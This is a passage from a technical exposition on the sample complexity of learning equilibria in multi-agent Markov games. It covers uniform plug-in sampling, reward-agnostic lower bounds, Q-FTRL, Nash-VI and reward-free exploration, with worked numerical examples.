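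Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Discounted Stochastic Two-Player Games with Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexity*, found an ε-optimal pair of strategies for turn-based zero-sum games with about SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, for ε below 1. No algorithm can do better, up to logarithmic factors, because single-agent problems are a special case in which one player controls no states, and they have the same lower bound. The algorithm also samples all state-action pairs equally, but it is a form of Q-learning, so it updates value estimates directly without storing an estimated model of the game. One could instead fix one player's strategy, solve the other player's decision problem, and then switch roles and repeat, but the best analysis of this approach requires about 1/(1−γ) rounds, each of which needs its own samples.

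Cui and Yang (2020) proved in *Minimax Sample Complexity for Turn-based Stochastic Game* that the plug-in method is also optimal for turn-based games. These games always have an equilibrium in which no player randomises. Cui and Yang perturb the rewards slightly so that the best action in each state is clearly better than the others, and a union bound then has to cover only finitely many candidate strategies.

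### Why uniform sampling is optimal for one agent

With one agent, any of the SA entries may contain the best action, so the learner has to test them all to the same accuracy. The lower bound formalizes this with a base problem and one variant per entry, in which a slight change in that entry's transition probability makes its action the best. An algorithm that samples an entry too rarely cannot tell that entry's variant from the base problem.

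For simultaneous games, this construction gives a lower bound of only S(A + B)/((1−γ)³ε²), by giving one player no influence over the game. Zhang and colleagues explain that raising the sum to a product would require a variant of the game for every joint action, in which a small change to that action's entry alone moves the equilibrium there. But a joint action is a deterministic equilibrium only if its payoff to player 1 is the highest in its column, where player 1 could switch, and the lowest in its row, where player 2 could switch. A small change to one entry rarely achieves both. Changing a whole row or column can work, but there are only A + B rows and columns in total.

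In a one-shot zero-sum game with k actions per player, about k log k/ε² payoff queries are enough to find an ε-Nash equilibrium, although the payoff table has k² entries. For k = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 9 million queries for a table of 100 million entries, ignoring constant factors.

Uniform sampling thus exceeds the lower bound for known rewards by a factor of AB/(A + B), which is between half the smaller action count and the full count. The method is therefore optimal only if one player has very few actions, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as optimal when one player has far more actions than the other. With 1,000 actions against 10, it uses about ten times as many samples as the lower bound. They conjectured that some other algorithm could reach A + B, and Q-FTRL, which adapts its sampling as it learns, later did so with a generative model.

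### When the rewards arrive after the samples

Adaptive sampling relies on knowing the rewards. In some applications the learner has to collect data before it knows the rewards, for instance because a designer will keep revising the reward function. Zhang and colleagues call an algorithm reward-agnostic if it finishes sampling before it sees any rewards.

A small two-step game shows how this affects the number of samples needed. Each player has ten actions, and each of the 100 joint actions leads to a good state with its own unknown probability and otherwise to a bad one. The learner finds out the rewards only after sampling. Player 1 gets 0.5 in the good state and nothing in the bad one. In the first step, player 1 gets 0.5 for the joint action (a, b), 0 for any other action against b, and 1 if player 2 answers a with anything other than b. Neither player gains by deviating from (a, b),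 so the value of the game is 0.5 plus half the probability that (a, b) leads to the good state.

A learner that knew the rewards beforehand would sample only that entry. With 738 samples, as before, it would estimate the probability to within 0.05 and the value to within 0.025. A reward-agnostic learner doesn't know which of the 100 joint actions will be (a, b), so it needs 738 samples of each, or 73,800 in total.

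Zhang and colleagues prove that this cost is unavoidable in general. In a two-player zero-sum discounted game with a generative model, suppose the learner samples first, then receives one reward function. It must return either an ε-Nash equilibrium or an estimate of the game's value accurate to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Then there are positive constants ε₀ and δ₀ such that, for all ε < ε₀ and δ < δ₀, the number of samples required is at least of order

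SAB · log(1/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²),

up to further logarithmic factors. The plug-in method matches this bound, so it is optimal for reward-agnostic learning.

In the proof's games, each joint action leads to its own waiting state, which gives a reward until play moves to a dead state with no reward. The learner has to estimate how long play stays in each waiting state. Each variant shortens one of these waits slightly, which makes that joint action's payoff the lowest in its row. The reward function revealed afterwards then lowers the other payoffs in its column just enough to make that joint action the equilibrium, which changing a single transition entry could not do. The waiting and dead states have only one joint action each, so SAB should be read as the number of available pairs of state and joint action.

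Uniform sampling can also handle several reward functions with relatively few extra samples. Preparing for M reward functions adds log M to the logarithm in the bound. For 100 states, ten actions per player, γ = 0.99 and δ = 5%, going from one reward function to 1,000 raises the sample count by about a third, ignoring constants. This guarantee covers a limited number of reward functions, whereas reward-free exploration, a related problem for learners that play the game, requires covering all reward functions at once.

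### Ten players with ten actions each

The number of samples that uniform sampling needs grows fastest with the number of players. Ten players with ten actions each have 10¹⁰ joint actions, but only 100 individual actions in total. Researchers call this growth the curse of multiple agents, or the curse of multi-agency. The table shows the plug-in rate for a game with 100 states, ten steps and ε = 1, a tenth of the largest possible value, ignoring constants and logarithms. It assumes a simulator that produces a million transitions per second.

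| Players | Joint actions | Samples | Simulator time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10⁷ | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 100 | 10⁸ | 1.7 minutes |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10⁹ | 17 minutes |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10¹¹ | 28 hours |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁶ | 317 years |

The lower bound for known rewards, H⁴S · max A_i/ε², stays at 10⁷ samples in every row. Uniform sampling takes so many calls because it samples each entry separately. In the ten-player game, even one sample per entry would take 10¹³ calls, or about 116 days. The union bound over joint actions adds little, since the natural logarithm of 10¹⁰ is only 23.

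## Adaptive sampling with a generative model

Uniform sampling covers many joint actions that the players would rarely use together. Li and colleagues' algorithm, Q-FTRL, avoids estimating each joint action separately. Each player estimates only how well their own actions do against the other players' current policies. The learner samples the other players' actions from those policies, so the joint actions it queries change as the policies change.

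The name refers to two older methods. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. Follow-the-Regularized-Leader (FTRL) is an online learning rule that favours actions that have done well but still randomises its choices.

### One round

Q-FTRL works backward from step H, running K rounds at each step before moving to the previous one. When it starts step h, it already has a fixed estimate V̂_{i,h+1}(s′) of the future reward player i can expect from each next state s′. This estimate is zero after the last step. Every player begins each step with a uniform policy in every state.

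In round k at step h, the learner does the following for each player i, each state s and each of that player's own actions a_i:

1. It fixes a_i, draws every other player's action from that player's current policy at s, and queries the oracle once with the resulting joint action **a**. The oracle returns a next state s′.
2. It adds the reward to the estimated value of s′, which gives a one-step look-ahead estimate of what a_i is worth:
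 q_k(s, a_i) = r_{i,h}(s, **a**) + V̂_{i,h+1}(s′).
3. It blends this estimate into a running average:
 Q_k(s, a_i) = (1 − α_k) Q_{k−1}(s, a_i) + α_k q_k(s, a_i).
4. It computes the player's policy for the next round by exponential weights:
 π_{k+1}(a_i | s) = exp(η_{k+1} Q_k(s, a_i)) / Σ_{a′} exp(η_{k+1} Q_k(s, a′)).

The formulas omit the player and the step from q, Q and π to keep them short. The number α_k is the weight of the newest sample. The number η_{k+1} determines how strongly the policy favours actions with a high average: at zero the policy is uniform, and at very large values it almost always picks the leader. Li and colleagues set

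α_k = c log K / (k − 1 + c log K) and η_{k+1} = √( log K / (α_k H) ),

where c is a constant of at least 24.

The exponential weights are the FTRL part. They give the policy that maximises the average payoff plus 1/η times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random it is. Without the entropy term, the player would always choose the action with the best record, which can do badly. For example, if action B pays 1 in odd rounds and action A pays 1 in even rounds, a player who always picks the leader, and picks A in a tie, earns nothing in 1,000 rounds, while either action alone would have earned 500. A standard bound guarantees that a player using FTRL here would earn at most about 53 less than the better action.

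### A round by hand

At the last step of the door game, the large sack in the vault pays 1 and the small one 0.5 if the players choose differently, and neither pays anything if they choose the same. Take K = 1,000, which is far fewer rounds than the theory requires but makes the arithmetic easy. Both players start by choosing each sack with probability ½. There is no next step, so the look-ahead estimate is just the reward. The four queries in the vault might come out like this:

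| Learning player | Own action | Other player's action, drawn at random | Estimate q₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | small | 1 |
| 1 | small | small | 0 |
| 2 | large | large | 0 |
| 2 | small | large | 0.5 |

In the first round α₁ = 1, so the running averages equal these estimates. With H = 2, η₂ is √(6.9/2), or about 1.86. Player 1 now reaches for the large sack with probability e^1.86 / (e^1.86 + 1) = 0.87, and Player 2 reaches for the small one with probability e^0.93 / (e^0.93 + 1) = 0.72.

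Against a partner who chooses at random, the large sack was the better choice for both players, worth 0.5 on average compared with 0.25 for the small one. After one round, player 1 usually goes for the large sack, so that sack is worth only about 0.13 to player 2 and the small one about 0.43. In the next round, when the learner tests player 1's actions, it therefore pairs them with player 2 choosing the small sack 72% of the time, up from 50%.

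### Closing a step

After K rounds, the learner needs a value for each state to pass back to step h − 1, and a policy for step h. Both are weighted averages over the rounds. The weight of round k is

w_k = α_k (1 − α_{k+1}) (1 − α_{k+2}) ⋯ (1 − α_K),

which is the share that round k's sample still has in the running average at the end. The weights add up to 1. The value estimate is

V̂_{i,h}(s) = min{ Σ_k w_k Σ_{a_i} π_k(a_i | s) q_k(s, a_i) + β_{i,h}(s), H − h + 1 }.

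The double sum is player i's average payoff over the rounds, β is a bonus, and H − h + 1 is the maximum total reward a player can receive from step h on.

The policy for step h is a mixture of the rounds' policies:

π̂_h(**a** | s) = Σ_k w_k π_{1,k}(a_1 | s) × ⋯ × π_{m,k}(a_m | s),

where π_{i,k} is player i's policy in round k. To carry it out, the players jointly draw a round number k with probability w_k, and then each independently follows their own policy from that round. The round number does the work that the shared coin did in the door game. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can drop the shared draw, and each uses the weighted average of their own policies. As with any CCE of such a game, this turns an ε-CCE into a 2ε-Nash equilibrium, so the learner runs the algorithm with half the target accuracy.

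Suppose the players in the vault settle on the division that the first round favoured. Ignoring the bonus, the vault is then worth about 1 to player 1 and 0.5 to player 2, and the hall at step 2 is worth 0.2 to each. Learning for step 1 uses these values. Even if player 1 always pushes, player 2's look-ahead estimates average 0.35 for pushing and 0.4 for waiting, so player 2 learns to wait, and player 1 then learns to wait too. This outcome is an equilibrium, but each player would have earned 0.475 if they had chosen the division in the vault with a shared coin flip. Q-FTRL guarantees that the outcome is stable, but chance determines which equilibrium the players reach.

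### Why the sum replaces the product

To player i, each round at step h looks like a single-agent problem with S × A_i entries, one for each state and action. The probability of moving from s to s′ after action a_i is an average over the other players' actions, weighted by their current policies. Drawing those actions from the policies and querying the model once gives an unbiased sample from that average, regardless of the number of joint actions. In the ten-player game with ten actions each, every state has 10¹⁰ joint actions, and a round queries 100 of them.

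The difficulty is that the other players are learning too, so this single-agent problem changes from round to round. An ordinary learning method assumes a fixed problem. FTRL makes no such assumption, because its guarantee holds for any sequence of payoffs, including one produced by opponents who adapt. The guarantee limits the player's regret, which here is

max over a of Σ_k w_k q_k(s, a) − Σ_k w_k Σ_{a_i} π_k(a_i | s) q_k(s, a_i).

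A player's regret is the amount by which the best single action would have beaten the player's actual policies over the K rounds, against the same opponents. Apart from sampling error, it is also what the player could gain at this state by ignoring the mixture π̂ and always playing that action. So if every player's regret is small, the mixture is close to a CCE, and no player needed to know the effect of any particular joint action. Jin and colleagues had already used one such learner per player to learn from play.

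The memory needed during learning shrinks in the same way, because each player stores tables over only their own actions. Players observe the reward and next state that follow from their own actions and don't need to see one another's. However, someone has to assemble the mixture at the end, which for a general-sum game means keeping the policies of every round. This takes K × S × H × ΣA_i numbers, where ΣA_i is the sum of the players' action counts. In a zero-sum game, the running averages are enough.

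### The number of samples

Each round at each step takes one query per state and individual action, so the total is K × S × H × ΣA_i. Li and colleagues prove that the output is an ε-CCE, or an ε-Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

K ≥ c_k · (H³/ε²) · log⁴( K S ΣA_i / δ )

for some constant c_k. Up to logarithms, the total is

H⁴ S (A_1 + ⋯ + A_m) / ε² samples.

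In the door game, this saves no samples over uniform sampling, since 2 + 2 = 2 × 2, but two players with ten actions each have 20 individual actions and 100 joint ones.

The logarithmic factors offset part of the reduction in samples, because this theorem has the fourth power of a logarithm and the plug-in theorem has only the first. The table uses the same values as before (100 states, ten steps, ten actions per player, ε = 1) with δ = 5%, and sets the unknown constants in both theorems to 1.

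| Players | Plug-in, rate only | Q-FTRL, rate only | Plug-in, with logarithms | Q-FTRL, with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| 5 | 10¹¹ | 5 × 10⁷ | 3.2 × 10¹² | 5.5 × 10¹³ |
| 7 | 10¹³ | 7 × 10⁷ | 3.7 × 10¹⁴ | 8.0 × 10¹³ |
| 10 | 10¹⁶ | 10⁸ | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |

Q-FTRL has the smaller sample bound from two players on if only the rates are compared, but only from seven players on if the bounds are compared as printed in the theorems. For ten players, a simulator that produces a million transitions per second would need about four years for Q-FTRL and 14,000 years for the plug-in method. These times are based on the proven guarantees. Q-FTRL may well need far fewer rounds than its theorem requires, but Li and colleagues' paper contains no experiments.

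For a fixed number of players, Q-FTRL's rate matches the known lower bound. The bound depends on the largest action count, while Q-FTRL's rate depends on the sum of the action counts because each player has a separate batch of queries. In the ten-player game, this gap is a factor of ten. Li and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could close it, and Chen and colleagues conjecture that one exists. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) replaces the sum with the largest count for a harder, robust version of the problem by using one batch of queries for all players, but its number of samples grows as 1/ε⁴.

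### Regret in terms of variance

Other FTRL-based methods had already replaced the product by a sum or a maximum, so the harder part of the result is the factor H³ in K, which a standard analysis does not give. If a player's payoffs lie between 0 and H, the usual bound on FTRL's regret over K rounds is 2H√(K ln A_i). *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) applies this form of the bound at each state and step. Dividing by K gives an average loss of 2H√(ln A_i / K) at one step. Over H steps the losses add up to about H²/√K, ignoring logarithms, so this analysis requires K of order H⁴/ε² for a total error of ε. The extra factor of H has the same cause as in the crude analysis of the plug-in method.

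A better bound replaces the range with the variance of the payoffs under the player's own policy. Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2008), in *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*, proved one for exponential weights. If V is the sum of these variances over all rounds, N the number of actions and E the range of the payoffs, the regret is at most

4√(V ln N) + 4E ln N + 6E.

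With ten actions, a million rounds and payoffs between 0 and 100, the range-based bound is about 303,000. If the payoffs typically have a standard deviation of 10 under the policy, the variance-based bound is about 62,000. A player who has settled on one action adds almost nothing to V, even if the actions they no longer use have very different payoffs.

Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven (2014) point out in *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* that a drawback of bounds like this one is that they are the same for every action, although some actions are easier to compete with than others. This drawback doesn't matter here because an equilibrium has to withstand the best deviation, whichever action that is.

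Li and colleagues write that a variance-style bound for FTRL was previously unavailable. This is true of the version they need. The 2008 result covers plain sums of payoffs, while Q-FTRL averages its payoffs with weights that favour recent rounds, and the new theorem extends the idea to such weighted averages. With Q-FTRL's learning rates, the regret of player i at one state and step is at most

10 √( c ℓ³ / (KH) ) · Σ_k w_k Var_k + 2 √( c H ℓ³ / K ), with ℓ = log(K A_i),

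where Var_k is the variance of q_k(s, a_i) when a_i is drawn from π_k. Without constants and logarithms, this is Var/√(KH) + √(H/K), where Var stands for the weighted average of the variances.

The two terms are equal when the variance is H because of the choice of η. FTRL's regret has one part that grows with η and the variance, and another that shrinks as η grows. Setting η = √(log K / (α H)) balances them for payoffs whose variance is about H. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues adjust η using the variances seen so far, whereas Q-FTRL fixes the whole schedule in advance. The fixed schedule is a poor choice in a state where the variance is much larger than H. For H = 100 and a variance of 10,000, the largest order possible, the bound is about 1,000/√K, while the range-based bound is of order 100/√K.

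The fixed schedule is still good enough, because a player cannot meet such variance at every step. The variances along an episode add up to order H², as they do for the plug-in method. Since the regret bound is linear in the variance, the losses over a whole episode add up to

H²/√(KH) + H √(H/K) = 2 √(H³/K),

however the variance is spread over the steps. Setting this to ε gives K of order H³/ε².

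### The bonus and the proof

The bonus β has the same shape as the regret bound:

β_{i,h}(s) = c_b √( L³ / (KH) ) · Σ_k w_k [ Var_k + H ], with L = log( K S ΣA_i / δ ),

where c_b is a constant. The learner can compute it from its own samples. Li and colleagues call this optimism, but here the bonus does not have to steer the learner toward neglected actions, since every action of every player gets exactly K queries in each state at each step.

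The bonus compensates for the regret. The average payoff over the K rounds may fall short of what the best single action would have earned by up to the regret. If the learner passed that average back to step h − 1 as the value of the state, it would understate what a deviating player could get there, and the error would grow with every step back. The proof uses induction from the last step to show that, with the bonus added, V̂ is at least as high as the value of the best deviation, measured on the samples drawn.

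The gain from the best deviation then splits into three parts:

- The difference between the deviation's true value and its value on the samples.
- The amount by which V̂ exceeds the value of the output policy on the samples.
- The difference between the output policy's value on the samples and its true value.

Of the three parts, the middle one is essentially the sum of the bonuses over the steps, and the other two are sampling errors. The learner chooses its queries in round k based on what it saw in earlier rounds, so the samples are not independent and Bernstein's inequality does not apply directly. Li and colleagues instead use Freedman's inequality, which extends Bernstein's to sequences where each draw may depend on earlier ones. It gives error terms with the same form as the bonus, a variance divided by √(KH), plus √(H/K), and each of the three parts is at most ε/3.

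All three rely on the variances adding up to order H². For a fixed policy and its true values, this follows from an exact identity, but the proof uses estimates that satisfy the backward recursion only approximately. The variance of the next value is the average of V_{h+1}² minus the square of the average of V_{h+1}. That average differs from V_h by at most the reward and a small error, so replacing its square with V_h² adds an error of order H. Over an episode, the remaining terms V_2² − V_1², V_3² − V_2² and so on cancel to −V_1². Since this is negative, the sum of the variances is at most the H errors of order H, which total order H².

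The weights w_k reduce the number of samples by a further factor of H compared with the online algorithms of Bai and colleagues, which give the t-th visit weight (H + 1)/(H + t). Q-FTRL's α_k uses the same formula with c log K in place of H + 1, so its largest weight is at most of order log K / K, compared with about H/K under the online rule. The number of samples needed for a weighted average grows in proportion to its largest weight. Q-FTRL does not need to reduce the weight of old rounds at a rate that depends on H, because the values at later steps are already fixed. It still reduces their weight because a single payoff can shift a policy a great deal early on, and the variance bound has an extra term for such rounds. That term becomes negligible because each round in the first half of the run has a weight of at most 1/K⁶.

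In practice, the constant matters more than the formula suggests. With c = 24 and a million rounds, c log K is about 330, which puts 96% of the weight on the last 1% of the rounds. The online rule discounts old rounds more slowly unless the horizon is longer than about 330 steps. The improvement is in the growth with H, but most of the data still has almost no effect on the final answer.

### What depends on the oracle

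Q-FTRL returns a Markov policy. The continuation values are fixed before sampling at step h begins, so each state needs only one mixture, however the players reached it. Li and colleagues attribute this to the generative model. V-learning, Jin and colleagues' online algorithm, returns history-dependent policies.

The guarantee also holds for every ε up to H, with no minimum sample size before the rate takes effect. For H = 100, the plug-in theorem covers gaps only up to 10, while Q-FTRL's theorem also covers a gap of 50, where H³/ε² is only 400. The oracle makes such low-accuracy guarantees easier to get, because every action in every state receives K samples from the start and the learner uses no data to reach the state. The bound becomes loose as ε approaches H, because every policy has a gap of at most H, yet at ε = H the theorem still requires K of order H, times the logarithms.

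In each round the player also learns a payoff for each of their actions, which online learning theory calls full information. A learner that plays the game gets only bandit feedback, the payoff of the action it took. The variance-based regret theorem covers only full information. Li and colleagues list extending it to bandit feedback as an open problem, along with optimal learning from local access or from play.

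Data from adaptive queries is useful for only one set of rewards, because the learner samples the joint actions that its current policies favour, and those policies depend on the rewards. If a designer later changes the reward function, the samples contain little information about the joint actions that players would choose under the new rewards, and the learner has to start again. This is why Q-FTRL does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' proof that reward-agnostic learning needs a number of samples proportional to the product of the action counts. With 20 individual actions and 100 joint actions, sampling uniformly once would take fewer samples than rerunning the adaptive learner for more than about five unrelated reward functions, ignoring logarithms.

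## Exploring with a learned model of the game

A learner that has to play each game from the start can still estimate the game and solve the estimated version, as the plug-in method does with an oracle. But its estimates are good only for situations it has visited, and the situations it visits depend on its estimates. In the door game, players who did badly on their first visits to the vault may stop pushing and never collect the data that would correct their estimates.

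The standard remedy is optimism, which gives rarely tried actions the highest value the learner's data allow. If an action is as good as its estimate, the players do well by choosing it. Otherwise they get a sample that lowers the estimate, so a bad action can mislead the learner only until the players have tried it often enough.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the learner keeps an upper and a lower estimate for every entry. Player 1 maximises the reward and acts on the upper estimate, while player 2 minimises it and acts on the lower one. A and B are the numbers of actions of the two players.

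### Two players and an untried entry

The one-shot game from the offline setting shows the effect. The learner has data on three of the four payoffs.

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | untried, between 0 and 1 | 0.75 |

The upper estimate of the untried payoff is 1 and the lower estimate is 0. In player 1's table, a₂ gives a higher payoff than a₁ whatever player 2 does (1 against 0.25, and 0.75 against 0.5). In player 2's table, b₁ gives a lower payoff than b₂ whatever player 1 does (0.25 against 0.5, and 0 against 0.75), and player 2 wants to minimize the payoff. So the players choose the untried entry (a₂, b₁), and one sample of it is enough to identify the correct equilibrium.

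### One episode of Nash-VI

Liu and colleagues extend this idea to games with many steps in an algorithm called Optimistic Nash Value Iteration, or Nash-VI. For every step, state and joint action, the learner stores how often the players have tried it and where it led. All upper values start at H and all lower values at 0. Each episode then has four parts:

1. **Estimate.** For every entry the players have visited, the learner sets P̂_h(s′ | s, a, b) to the share of visits that led to s′.
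2. **Compute bounds.** Working backward from step H, it computes an upper and a lower value for each visited entry:
 Q⁺(s, a, b) = min{ r + P̂V⁺ + γ + β, H }
 Q⁻(s, a, b) = max{ r + P̂V⁻ − γ − β, 0 }
 Here P̂V⁺ and P̂V⁻ are the averages of the next step's upper and lower values over the estimated next states, and β and γ are bonuses.
3. **Choose a joint policy.** At each state, before moving back a step, it finds a CCE of the one-shot game in which player 1 receives Q⁺ and player 2 pays Q⁻. The averages of Q⁺ and Q⁻ under this joint policy become V⁺(s) and V⁻(s).
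4. **Play and update.** The players follow the joint policy for one episode, and the learner adds the H transitions to its counts.

The learner also stores the joint policy that has so far had the smallest difference V⁺ − V⁻ at the start state. At the end, it returns that policy's marginals, so each player acts independently.

The first bonus, β, covers ordinary sampling error. After t visits to an entry, it is √(Var/t) + H²S/t up to constants and logarithms, where Var is the estimated variance of the next step's value. The second bonus, γ, is a small multiple of 1/H times the average difference between V⁺ and V⁻ at the next step. It is the main new idea in Nash-VI and addresses a problem that the plug-in method avoids.

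With an oracle, the values at later steps are independent of the samples at step h, but in play they depend on those samples because the transitions at step h determine which later states the players see. A union bound over all possible values would handle this dependence, but it would make the bonus about √S times larger and multiply the number of episodes by S. Liu and colleagues instead split the value of the best deviation into two parts. The first is the value of the game at its Nash equilibrium, which does not depend on the data, so the small bonus β covers its error. The second is the difference between the value of the best deviation and that equilibrium value. This difference is at most V⁺ − V⁻, so the error it causes shrinks as the bounds approach each other, and γ covers that error.

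### Why a CCE at each state

The game that the learner solves in part 3 is not zero-sum, even though the real game is, because the two players use different tables. In the example above, player 1 expects to gain 1 from the untried entry, while player 2 expects to lose 0. Finding a Nash equilibrium is therefore PPAD-hard, but a CCE can be found with a linear program with A + B constraints. Liu and colleagues credit Xie and colleagues (2020) with the idea of using a CCE here.

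The learner has to choose both players' policies together. Neither player can pick the best action from their own table alone because, as Bai and Jin (2020) point out in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, the best action depends on how the other player will act.

A CCE is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, but it has the one property that the proof needs. Let μ and ν be the two players' marginal policies. By the definition of a CCE, player 1 gains nothing in the upper table by switching to any fixed action against ν:

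V⁺(s) = average of Q⁺ under the CCE ≥ max over a of [ average of Q⁺(s, a, b) with b drawn from ν ].

If Q⁺ is at least as high as the true value of every entry when player 1 plays a best response from the next step on, the right-hand side is at least what player 1 could really get by deviating. Therefore V⁺ is too. The bonuses make Q⁺ high enough at the previous step, and the argument continues back to step 1. The same reasoning with the lower table shows that V⁻ is at most what player 1 gets from μ when player 2 plays a best response. Subtracting the two gives

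equilibrium gap of (μ, ν) ≤ V⁺ − V⁻ at the start state.

The gap here is the sum of the two players' possible gains. The learner can compute the right-hand side from its own data, so it can stop as soon as V⁺ − V⁻ falls below ε. In an easy game this may take far fewer episodes than the worst case.

This approach requires a lot of computation. With 100 states and ten steps, the learner solves up to 1,000 linear programs before every episode. During training, the players must also share random draws to carry out the CCE. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play under Adaptivity Constraints* (2024) addresses a related burden, the number of times the players switch policies. It proves that about log log K batches of episodes are enough, which is less than four for a trillion episodes, ignoring constants. Its algorithm needs about H³S²AB/ε² episodes, S times the leading rate of Nash-VI.

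### Why the bounds approach each other

Each visit to an entry shrinks its bonus, and the difference between the bounds consists of bonuses. Along an episode, the difference at step h is on average at most

2β + (1 + c/H) × (the difference at step h + 1) + an error term that shrinks like 1/t,

where the constant c accounts for γ and the estimation error. Over H steps the factor (1 + c/H) multiplies to at most e^c, however long the horizon. This is why γ can be added at every step without making the bound grow with H. The difference at the start is therefore at most a constant times the sum of the bonuses that the players meet along the way.

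Suppose first that β is H/√t. An entry that the players visit n times contributes at most H(1 + 1/√2 + ... + 1/√n), which is less than 2H√n. There are HSAB entries and KH visits in K episodes, and the sum of these bounds is largest when the visits are spread evenly, so the total is at most 2H × √(HSAB × KH) = 2H²√(SABK). Dividing by K gives an average difference of at most 2H²√(SAB/K), which falls to ε after about H⁴SAB/ε² episodes.

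The variance-based bonus saves a factor of H, for the same reason as with an oracle. The result is

H³SAB/ε² episodes, or H⁴SAB/ε² samples,

which is the plug-in method's rate, although the guarantee holds only from the fixed start state. Rarely reached states do not raise this leading rate. Their bonuses stay large, but the players meet them in only a few episodes, so they add little to the average.

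Nash-VI also has low regret. Over T = KH steps of play, the equilibrium gaps of the policies it uses add up to about √(H²SABT), so most of these policies are close to equilibrium once K is large.

### The minimum number of episodes

The full theorem has a second term. With high probability, Nash-VI returns an ε-Nash equilibrium after about

H³SAB/ε² + H³S²AB/ε episodes,

up to constants and logarithms. The second term comes from the part of the bonus equal to H²S/t. That part exceeds H, the largest possible value, until the players have visited an entry more than HS times. In a game with 100 states and ten steps, an entry needs about 1,000 visits before its bounds improve on 0 and H. For the ten-step lock, with its two states, the number is 20, so the learner presses a wrong combination about 20 times before it starts to count against it.

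The first term is larger only when ε is below 1/S. With 100 states, this requires a gap below 0.01 in a game whose values go up to H. For a zero-sum game the size of the lock and ε = 0.5, each term equals 32,000 episodes. Their sum is still far below the 3.2 million episodes of Optimistic Nash Q-learning, the earlier method.

Chen and colleagues report that model-based algorithms for single agents reach the optimal rate even when data are scarcest. So exploring with a learned model does not always require a large minimum number of samples, though the analysis of Nash-VI still requires one.

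### From VI-ULCB to Q-learning

Bai and Jin's algorithm VI-ULCB was the first to reach a regret of order √T in zero-sum Markov games without assuming a simulator or easily reachable states. It used upper and lower values, and its larger bonus, with the extra √S, meant it needed H⁴S²AB/ε² episodes. It also solved for a Nash equilibrium of the two-table game at each state, which could take exponential time, though Bai and Jin note that practical solvers usually find the equilibrium quickly and that the step is trivial in turn-based games. Nash-VI removed a factor of HS from the rate and made the computation polynomial. *Improving Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2023) reached the same leading rate, H³SAB/ε², with a form of Q-learning that stores value estimates but no table of transitions.

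Earlier forms of Q-learning gave old visits less and less weight, which made their estimates less accurate. Feng and colleagues split the next step's value into a reference value and a correction. The reference hardly changes once the learner has enough data, so the learner can use all visits to estimate its average. Only the correction needs recent visits, and because it is small, the learner can estimate it well enough from fewer samples. This method came from single-agent learning, where the upper value can only fall over time and the latest one is always the best reference. In a game, the upper value at a state can rise again because the learner may pick a different CCE. Their algorithm therefore takes its reference from the pair of upper and lower values with the smallest difference so far.

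The table compares the bounds for 100 states, ten steps, ten actions per player and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. VI-explore, a second algorithm by Bai and Jin, runs in polynomial time.

| Algorithm | Leading term, in episodes | Lower-order term, in episodes |
|---|---|---|
| VI-ULCB | 10¹⁰ | none |
| VI-explore | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁷ |
| Nash-VI | 10⁷ | 10⁹ |
| Q-learning of Feng and colleagues | 10⁷ | 2 × 10²⁰ |

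If only the leading terms are counted, Nash-VI appears to need a thousandth as many episodes as VI-ULCB, but including the second term raises this to a tenth. Feng and colleagues' theorem states only the leading rate, so the last entry comes from a lemma in their proof, where the accumulated error over T steps of play includes a term S²(AB)^(3/2)H⁸T^(1/4). Dividing that term by the number of episodes K and setting the result equal to ε gives about H¹¹S^(8/3)(AB)²/ε^(4/3) episodes. The two rates are therefore equal only for extremely small ε. At practical accuracies Nash-VI has a much stronger guarantee, and Q-learning's advantage is that it uses less memory. Nash-VI stores up to ten million transition counts in this game, while a table of Q-values has 100,000 entries.

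### More than two players

The same approach works for m players with general payoffs. The learner keeps an upper and a lower value for each player and computes an equilibrium of the upper values at each state. Liu and colleagues prove that it finds an approximate equilibrium after about

H⁴S² ∏A_i / ε² episodes.

The algorithm finds the same type of equilibrium that it computes at each state, which may be a Nash equilibrium, a CE or a CCE. The Nash version is as data-efficient as the others, but it may take exponential time.

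The rate is HS times worse than in the two-player zero-sum case because neither γ nor the variance-based bonus works in general-sum games. The split behind γ uses the game's equilibrium value, which is unique in a zero-sum game. A general-sum game can have many equilibria with different values, so there is no fixed table of values to compare against. The product of the action counts is a bigger problem than the extra factor of HS. For ten players with ten actions each, 100 states, ten steps and ε = 1, the bound is 10¹⁸ episodes.

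### Exploring before the rewards are known

Nash-VI, like Q-FTRL, collects data that suit only one set of rewards. Reward-free exploration avoids this by collecting data before the rewards are known.

VI-explore gathers data for one state at a time. For each state, the learner sets a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and treats the two players as one agent with AB actions. A single-agent algorithm then finds a policy that reaches the state as often as possible, which the learner plays. This takes about H⁵S²AB/ε² episodes plus the large second term in the table.

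Liu and colleagues' algorithm VI-Zero explores the whole game at once. It runs the upper half of Nash-VI with every reward set to zero:

U_h(s, a, b) = min{ P̂U_{h+1} + β, H }.

Since there are no rewards, U consists only of bonuses. It is large for joint actions that lead, now or later, to entries with few visits, so it measures how wrong the learner's value estimates could be. The players cooperate and always choose the joint action with the largest U. After K episodes, the learner keeps the transition estimates from the episode with the smallest U at the start state.

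The learner then receives the rewards, adds them to the estimated transitions and solves the resulting game with any Nash solver. For N reward functions that do not depend on the exploration data, the Nash equilibria of all N estimated games are, with high probability, ε-Nash equilibria of the real ones after about

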